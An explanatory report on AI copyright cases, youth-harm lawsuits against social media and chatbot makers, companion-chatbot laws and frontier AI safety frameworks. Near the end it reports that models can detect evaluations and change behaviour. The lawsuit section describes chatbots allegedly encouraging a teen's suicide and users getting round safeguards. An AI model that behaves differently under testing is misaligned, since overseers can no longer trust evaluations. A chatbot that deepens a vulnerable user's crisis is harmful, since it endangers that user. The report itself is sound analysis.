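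Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, so its use differed from Westlaw's. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court looked at the final purpose instead. Both companies used headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross openly hoped to replace Westlaw. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million public court opinions, but used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

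Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect a phrase if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force, because a headnote is supposed to restate a judge's point accurately and briefly. By contrast, Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, treats the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. But a chatbot trained on text from across the internet has a much stronger argument that its copying serves a different purpose than Ross's system had, since that system wrote nothing of its own and competed directly with the source it copied.

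### Where the law stands in America and Europe

European law has no general fair use defence. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right. In November 2025 a Munich court held that this did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word from simple prompts, so the court treated the models themselves as containing copies. A week earlier, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich judges had proof of memorisation and Getty had dropped its main claim about training, which had taken place outside Britain.

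| Case | Ruling so far | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Copying to build a rival search tool is not fair use | Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear it |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training is fair use, a pirated library is not | Settled, with appeals against the settlement |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training was fair use on the evidence offered | Trial to come on other issues |
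| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | None on fair use | Summary judgment motions pending |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | None on fair use | Hearings in October 2026 |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich) | Memorised lyrics are copies | OpenAI appealed |
| *Getty v. Stability AI* (London) | The model is not an infringing copy | Getty got permission to appeal |

The status of Ross's case comes from Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, and that of *Kadrey* from a July 2026 summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026).

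Very little of this law binds other courts. The Third Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and it concerned a product that generates no text. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a growing consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but that consensus was among trial judges. They disagree about market dilution, pirated sources and lost licensing fees. Alsup treated pirated sources as a separate use, and Chhabria did not. The trial judge in Ross's case counted harm to a possible market for training data, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted, while Alsup and Chhabria refused to.

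The New York Times case may settle more, since publishers there assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The Justice Department has backed OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on fair use. In the lyrics case, which concerns 499 songs, Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that Judge Eumi Lee suggested in October that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at a later hearing. Neither remark is a good basis for predicting the result.

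### The Bartz settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over its pirated library, with damages for each book. For 482,460 books, the usual minimum of $750 came to about $362 million and the maximum of $150,000 to about $72 billion. The company settled in the late summer of 2025 for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out the terms:

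- Anthropic pays about $3,000 per book before costs and fees, which authors and publishers share.
- It destroys its copies of the pirated files.
- Owners give up claims over past copying and training, but not over anything Claude writes or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.
- Books that are not on the list stay outside the deal, and their owners can still sue.

By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the books in the Anthropic settlement, and the owners of only 1,802 books had opted out. Some class members asked the court to impose a licensing scheme or delete the models, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín held that such remedies went beyond the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against her approval of the settlement.

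The settlement created no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to review Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a class, but the settlement ended the dispute before the court could set a precedent on that question. Alsup's ruling on fair use never reached an appeals court either, so other judges can follow it, follow Chhabria's or ignore both.

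The settlement cost Anthropic about $3,000 per pirated book, while a second-hand copy costs a few dollars, so developers now have a financial reason to buy books rather than pirate them. It may not fully explain why Anthropic changed its own practice, however, because the company had started to buy and scan printed books early in 2024, months before the authors sued. Not every company can afford to settle, either. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of being sued, five years before it lost its appeal.

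### Lawsuits and licensing deals

Since 2023 AI companies have signed licences with many large publishers, and some of these licences clearly resulted from lawsuits. Warner Music settled with the AI music companies Suno and Udio and planned joint products with both, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI signed deals with the *Financial Times* and News Corp in the months after the *New York Times* sued it in December 2023.

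Other deals are harder to attribute to litigation. OpenAI had licensed material from the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer before the *Times* sued, though authors and artists had already sued AI companies by then. The *Times* licensed its work to Amazon in 2025 without suing it. Disney had no lawsuit against OpenAI when it agreed in December 2025 to license its characters and invest $1 billion. Many of these contracts also provide things that a fair use ruling would not, such as prompt access to articles behind a paywall. Deals continued after the developers' court victories in June 2025, which suggests that fear of the courts was not the only motive.

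Why AI companies buy licences matters in court because the fourth fair use factor considers the effect on the market for a work. If publishers normally sell licences for training, unlicensed training costs them income. Sag replies that licences bought for access or to avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. Otherwise owners could sue, collect settlements and then cite the settlements as proof of the market they had lost. The argument is persuasive for deals that end lawsuits but weaker for deals between companies that were not in dispute. Most deals so far have gone to companies with large catalogues, not to individual writers.

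### robots.txt and its limits

Website owners have an older way to refuse copying, which did not come from a court or legislature. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that sites keep a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Most search engines obeyed it, and they had good reason to, since site owners wanted visitors and search companies wanted pages to show them. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, and the 1994 convention set no penalties for doing so.

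AI weakened the exchange because a chatbot can answer a question without sending the reader anywhere. *terms.txt*, a 2026 proposal for a replacement, cites a study in which the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it did not, though Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Many sites responded by shutting crawlers out. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter among the most actively maintained sites in several training collections, according to *terms.txt*.

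Evidence on whether bots comply with robots.txt is mixed. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested different kinds of bot and found that they complied less as the rules became stricter. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied fairly well, though slightly less than the crawlers of search-optimisation companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one earlier study that found moderate compliance by AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respectful. Part of the disagreement comes from spoofing, in which one crawler pretends to be another, so a company can be blamed for a bot it does not run. TollBit, which sells websites a way to charge crawlers, found that about 13 per cent of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025.

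American courts have given robots.txt little force. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that by ignoring its robots.txt file, OpenAI had broken the DMCA's ban on bypassing technical locks. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign that asks people to keep off the grass. A site owner's failure to opt out can matter more. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court held that a writer who knew how to keep Google from storing copies of his pages, and chose not to, had in effect given permission. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that news publishers now dispute a similar argument from OpenAI.

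In the EU, robots.txt can have legal consequences because the 2019 directive lets owners reserve their rights by "machine-readable means". The copyright chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to follow robots.txt. German judges have disagreed about what else counts as machine-readable. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a reservation in ordinary prose might be enough, since AI can now read it. The appeal court ruled in December 2025 that such a notice was not machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place.

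## Lawsuits over harm to young users of social media and chatbots

For a quarter of a century, Section 230 blocked most American lawsuits over what people saw online, except copyright claims, which it never covered. In March 2026 two juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and one of them also found against Google's YouTube. The plaintiffs in both cases sued over the companies' own conduct rather than their users' posts. Families of young people who died after long conversations with AI chatbots have made a similar argument in their lawsuits.

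### Section 230 and *Zeran*

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling made it legally safer for services to remove nothing. To remove this incentive, Congress provided in Section 230 that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplies.

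The first appeal court to interpret the statute read it very broadly. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and told buyers to ring "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received death threats and, at the worst point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement, but others appeared. Zeran sued for negligence, arguing that once he had complained, AOL should have removed the posts quickly and screened for new ones.

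The Fourth Circuit rejected this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), for these reasons:

1. Deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post is a publisher's work, so a suit over such a decision treats the service as a publisher.
2. Liability that begins when someone complains is only one form of a publisher's liability, so Section 230 bars that too.
3. If complaints created liability, services would find it safest to remove whatever anyone complained about.

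Most other courts followed *Zeran*, so a service could ignore a notice about a death threat, although ignoring a copyright notice would put its safe harbour at risk. Justice Clarence Thomas criticised this reading in 2020. He pointed out that the common law had long treated distributors, such as booksellers, separately from publishers and held them liable for material they knew to be unlawful, and that Congress had not mentioned distributors. His reading fits the statute's words at least as well, but the *Zeran* court's third reason was a sound prediction, since Europe's takedown rules have drawn the same complaint.

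### The design theory

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat, which had a Speed Filter that let users put their current speed on a photo. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that its maker, Snap, knew this.

A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) because the parents were suing Snap as the manufacturer of a product, and a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product has nothing to do with publishing. Snap could have met that duty by changing the filter, without monitoring or removing any messages. Snap had also created the filter itself, so it was not information supplied by a user.

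*Lemmon* was an easy case for this theory, since the Speed Filter would have been dangerous whatever the photograph showed. Feeds are a harder case because endless scrolling keeps people on an app only if they want to see the next post. Critics therefore say that a claim about the scrolling is really a claim about the posts. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the combined social media cases, considered the features one at a time. She let the plaintiffs sue over several, including weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms.

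Appeal courts have also disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it from a suit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died copying a video the app had shown her. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's recommendations. The Third Circuit's view creates a different problem for plaintiffs, because a company can claim First Amendment protection for its own speech, though winning on either defence weakens the other.

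### What the companies had already promised

The companies had made voluntary promises about young users for years. In May 2008 Facebook agreed on safety principles with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia, a few months after MySpace did the same. It promised, among other things, to keep working on age verification and to make it harder for adults to search for minors. Facebook, MySpace, YouTube's owner Google and others signed a set of European principles in 2009. When the European Commission had 14 sites tested in 2011, only Bebo and MySpace limited minors' profiles to approved contacts by default. Instagram adopted that default for new users under 16 in 2021.

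Instagram introduced parental supervision in the United States in March 2022, six months after the former employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's research on teenagers. *The Washington Post* reported that by the end of that year fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had switched the feature on. In September 2024 Instagram moved its young users into Teen Accounts, with private profiles and limits on who could message them. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, and academic researchers then tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools and reported in 2025 that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading. Béjar has since testified against the company, but others could repeat the tests.

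### The Los Angeles verdict

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at either nine (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026) or 11 (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). She testified that she became addicted as a child, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

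Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, and relied heavily on Meta's files. One document said that to win over teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Meta estimated that more than 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015, according to the plaintiff's lawyers' account in National Law Review's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*.

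The companies mainly disputed causation. Meta's lawyers pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home and argued that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her illness. YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media, and that she had watched an average of about a minute a day of Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. To win under California law, Kaley had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree.

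On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, ten jurors found for the plaintiff, MLex reported. They found that both companies had negligently designed or operated their platforms and failed to warn of the danger. They awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding malice, oppression or fraud, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 per cent. The jury's findings were about negligence, which concerns the companies' care more than the state of the product, although some news reports said it had found the apps to be defective products.

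Because of Section 230, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had told the jurors to ignore the content of what Kaley watched. The obvious question for the appeal is whether anyone can do this. Kuhl refused a new trial in early June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). If the appeal court agrees with the companies about Section 230, the verdict could be overturned without anyone reconsidering the evidence on Kaley's health.

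Kaley's was a bellwether case, which lawyers try first to learn what thousands of similar claims are worth. Few others have reached a jury. The next two teenagers settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies in May. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, with two more teenagers as plaintiffs, began on 28 October. Meta had settled with one of them days earlier and settled with the other on 30 October, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, accused the companies of running away from their own test cases. But settling is also an ordinary way to avoid an adverse precedent, and the sums may be small. Until an appeal court rules, these cases do not oblige any other judge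 to accept the design theory.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over its public statements and the design of its apps. The state accused Meta of telling parents its apps were safe while its own research showed otherwise and predators used them to find children. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher. A claim that a company lied about its product resembles the deception cases that the FTC brings against advertisers. It is also a simpler way around Section 230 than the design theory, because nobody disputes who made the statements.

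New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes two phases of the state's case against Meta. In the first, a jury heard the claims under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and on 24 March found 75,000 violations. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each violation. The state had asked for about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

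In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August, without a jury, that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old ground for suing over harm to a whole community, such as pollution. He compared the platforms to factories and psychological harm to their pollution, and found that they were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*. New Mexico generally does not allow damages for this kind of nuisance, so he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, as IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains. Of this, $420 million is for treatment.

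The order, which lasts five years, also limits New Mexicans under 18 to 90 hours a month on the apps, hides the number of likes, restricts AI chatbots and requires warnings. Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendations, the features at the centre of the Los Angeles trial. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he reasoned that the whole industry uses them, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. In the 1932 tug case, Learned Hand refused to let an industry's general practice excuse a dangerous omission. The two decisions do not conflict, because Biedscheid was choosing a remedy, not setting a standard of care.

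Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expects the appeal to take months or years. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a far larger penalty, $25 billion, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal that order too.

### Meta's settlement with the other states

Most other states had also sued Meta in 2023. Four of those cases, brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with nearly every state and several territories, though not with Florida, New Mexico or Texas. It admitted no wrongdoing. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls the agreement the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from those with the tobacco companies.

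The agreement covers much of what Instagram's own tools do, but its terms are stricter. The right-hand column comes from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| | Teen Accounts, 2024 | Settlement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | A reminder to leave after 60 minutes | A two-hour limit that only a parent can lift |
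| Night | Notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The same, plus no access from midnight to 6 a.m. without a parent's consent |
| Likes | Visible unless the user hid them | Hidden from users under 18 |
| Outside checks | None required | An independent auditor with access to internal data |

Under its teen social media settlement, Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). In that case, Meta's daily limit for teenagers would also drop to an hour and its night block would lengthen. This is an unusual attempt to turn one company's settlement into an industry norm. The 1998 tobacco settlement protected the companies that signed it by having states charge companies that didn't sign, whereas this one gives states a direct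 financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. It also gives Meta some protection against losing teenagers to a less restricted app.

The parties proposed a consent judgment, so a court could punish a breach once a judge had approved the terms. Day-to-day supervision looks weaker. Meta must draw up a plan if the auditor finds a serious weakness, but it need not follow the auditor's recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may never see whether the limits work.

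The strongest criticism concerns age checks. Meta must estimate the age of every user in the participating states, and it must treat new users as teenagers if they have not been checked after two weeks, unless the terms allow an exception. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues in Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) that this threatens adults' privacy and anonymity, and makes Meta collect more data about teenagers when the states should have made it collect less. He is right about the threat to adults, who had no part in the negotiations. But a time limit for minors is useless if a 13-year-old can avoid it by entering a false birthday, so critics who want the limits without the checks have to explain how to enforce them.

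### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with bots based on *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had recently rehired the founders and licensed their technology. She alleged that the company had designed the app to seem human, and had let a child hold sexual and emotionally dependent conversations with it without adequate warnings or age checks.

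Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked the court to dismiss the case. Section 230 covers information from "another" provider, and a company can hardly say that about answers its own chatbot wrote. Courts had rejected similar claims over songs, films and video games on First Amendment grounds, including a California suit by the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to an Ozzy Osbourne song. Character.AI argued that a conversation with a character deserves the same protection, and that its users have a right to receive the words regardless of who or what produced them.

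In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. She also held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

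The argument from listeners seems to me harder to dismiss than the ruling suggests, since a reader's interest in a text does not depend much on who wrote it. But even if chatbot output is speech, a case like Garcia's could still go ahead. Leaving out an age check or crisis warning does not express an idea, and a court could require either without deciding what a chatbot may say. No jury or appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms.

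### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that it discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical help with his plans. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing interrupted the conversations. The parents also allege that the company cut short safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, to release it before a competing launch by Google.

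OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered in November 2025 that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards and using it without a parent's consent. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product as it was built to work. Even if ChatGPT did direct him to help that often, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company that had repeatedly detected a child in danger would have done more. The terms of use seem a weak defence, because a company that sells to the public expects teenagers to ignore them.

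Other families then sued, including a Canadian mother whose case Law360 covers in *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that more than 20 suits against OpenAI were pending by June 2026, and that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In the complaint, Attorney General James Uthmeier calls ChatGPT a dangerous product, blames it for users' suicides and says it played a part in mass shootings. He wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

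In one of those shootings, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss her case. It denies that it could have foreseen the attack or that it had a duty to give a warning that might have stopped it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

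Her case is harder than the Raines' because the person harmed was not the user, and American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. But in *Tarasoff* (1976) California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, and Florida's courts recognise a duty when a defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. Much depends on what the gunman typed. If he described his plans, OpenAI's position resembles the therapist's, but if he asked only for facts that a library could supply, OpenAI has the better argument. A duty to report users would force companies to watch private conversations more closely, and they would probably report many harmless people.

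Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier is seeking a state law that would make companies pay heavy fines, compensate victims and accept outside monitors if their chatbots play a role in crimes. He may not want to wait for the courts.

### Did the lawsuits change the chatbots?

Both companies changed their products soon after families sued them.

| Pressure | Change |
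|---|---|
| 22 October 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | The same day: the company announces pop-ups directing users to a suicide helpline and reminders after an hour's use |
| 9 December 2024: two families sue Character.AI in Texas | 12 December: it announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| 26 August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | 2 September: OpenAI announces parental controls, which it launches on 29 September |
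| 13 October 2025: California's governor signs a chatbot law. 28 October: two senators propose a ban on companion chatbots for minors | 29 October: Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

The dates are only weak evidence that the lawsuits prompted the new safety features. Garcia's filing cannot have started the work that Character.AI announced that day, because safety features take longer than a day to build. The company might have begun after Sewell's death, or when it learned that a suit or a newspaper story was coming. OpenAI said in September that its work was already under way. The filings most likely affected when the features were released, since a company with a half-finished feature has a strong reason to release it once the parents of a child who died are speaking on television.

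The cause of the under-18 ban is even harder to identify. By late October 2025, Character.AI faced more lawsuits, an FTC inquiry into seven chatbot companies, and the two laws in the table, one of which was only proposed. Garcia and Adam's father had also testified at a Senate hearing. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the ban.

Meta is a rough comparison, because it changed its chatbots without a similar suit from a bereaved family. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters. So bad publicity and attention from legislators can produce similar changes on their own. The lawsuits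 probably still mattered, because much of the publicity about Character.AI and OpenAI came from the complaints, which contained conversations that only the families and the companies had seen.

### Companion chatbot statutes

California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Steve Padilla had introduced it a year earlier, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. It applies to chatbots that meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship, and exempts customer service bots. An operator has to:

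- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- keep and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images.

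From July 2027 operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The right to sue matters even when the damages are small, because a plaintiff no longer has to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have had a crisis procedure.

The bill's rules for children apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, which is their main weakness. An operator that never checks ages may know of few minors, so the rules do least on the services where children most need protection. Australia's chatbot codes, by contrast, required high-risk services to check ages. On the day he signed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter one that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the operator could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably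 capable of certain harms. He said it might in effect ban minors from using such tools altogether.

New York acted slightly earlier. Its law, passed in the 2025 budget, took effect that November. It also requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The legislators behind both laws acted on allegations, which was quicker than waiting for a court to find that a chatbot had caused a death. Their rules are modest enough to be sensible even if the companies won every case.

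### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Lawyers, senators and headline writers have called these cases the technology industry's "Big Tobacco" moment. The comparison works best for internal documents. Meta's memos on attracting children played roughly the same role for the Los Angeles jury as R.J. Reynolds's papers on young smokers had in the 1990s. Unlike the tobacco cases, the chatbot cases have a nearly complete record of the victim's contact with the product. The Raines found the transcript of Adam's chatbot conversations on his phone.

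Causation is much harder to prove for social media than for smoking. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer about 15 to 30 times, and by the 1990s few scientists outside the tobacco industry disputed the link. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Some teenagers may still be badly harmed while others benefit, and a jury decides about one person. Kaley's jurors had to weigh the effects of her home life against those of her phone, without physical evidence comparable to a lung tumour. She still won the first trial, whereas smokers lost for four decades. Her age must be part of the reason, because it is difficult to persuade a jury that a nine-year-old accepted the risk.

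The other large difference from tobacco is free speech. Tobacco companies could use the First Amendment only to defend their advertising, because cigarettes express nothing. Feeds and chatbot answers consist of words and pictures, and judges have cited free speech in blocking several state laws that require age checks for social media. A settlement can avoid that obstacle because a company can give up rights that a legislature could not take from it, as tobacco companies did when they agreed to stop advertising on billboards. But the users whose ages Meta will now check have not given up their own rights, and they may sue next.

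The tobacco agreement also worked partly by making cigarettes more expensive. Instagram is free, and about $1.2 billion a year is well under 1 per cent of Meta's revenue, about $200 billion in 2025. Any benefit to teenagers will have to come from the time limits and other design rules, and from whatever the states do with the money.

The cases will also differ in how much the public learns from them. The tobacco companies had to keep millions of internal documents on public websites, and researchers still use them. The public may never read Meta's audits, and the Character.AI families settled privately, so other chatbot companies cannot learn from those deals what precautions a court would expect. If Florida's suit ends in a settlement, the terms are more likely to be public, since a state that claims to protect its residents has to tell them what it obtained.

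## Frontier AI commitments and the laws that adopted them

The lawsuits against chatbot makers concern past harm, but developers of frontier AI also warn of harm that has not yet happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A court cannot award damages for harm that has not happened. The companies themselves wrote the first rules on these risks, in promises to governments and in published policies. In 2025 the European Union, California and New York based legal duties on parts of these policies.

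### Promises in Washington and Seoul

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test models before release, with outside help, for dangers such as assistance with weapons or hacking (a practice called red-teaming);
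2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people to recognise AI-generated sound and pictures;
6. publish what their models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
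8. use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A company could therefore release a model as powerful as its rivals' best without the promises applying to it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Both versions were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Neither had penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

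In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were a more international group than those on the White House list, and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. This went well beyond the White House commitments, which required companies to test their models but not to respond in any particular way if a test went badly.

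METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by March 2025. Several signatories had missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them for it.

### How a company's framework works

Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within eight months. They differ in detail but share a basic form:

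1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would become a serious threat.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule this out, it applies the safeguards that it has linked to that threshold.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back from release or, at the highest levels, from further development.

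In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the company's framework. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that it had. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the framework required stronger safeguards for it.

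The second step is the most fragile. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, in which case published test results do not settle whether the model is safe. ACUS's condition that rules can be applied objectively is even harder to meet if the product behaves differently when it is being tested.

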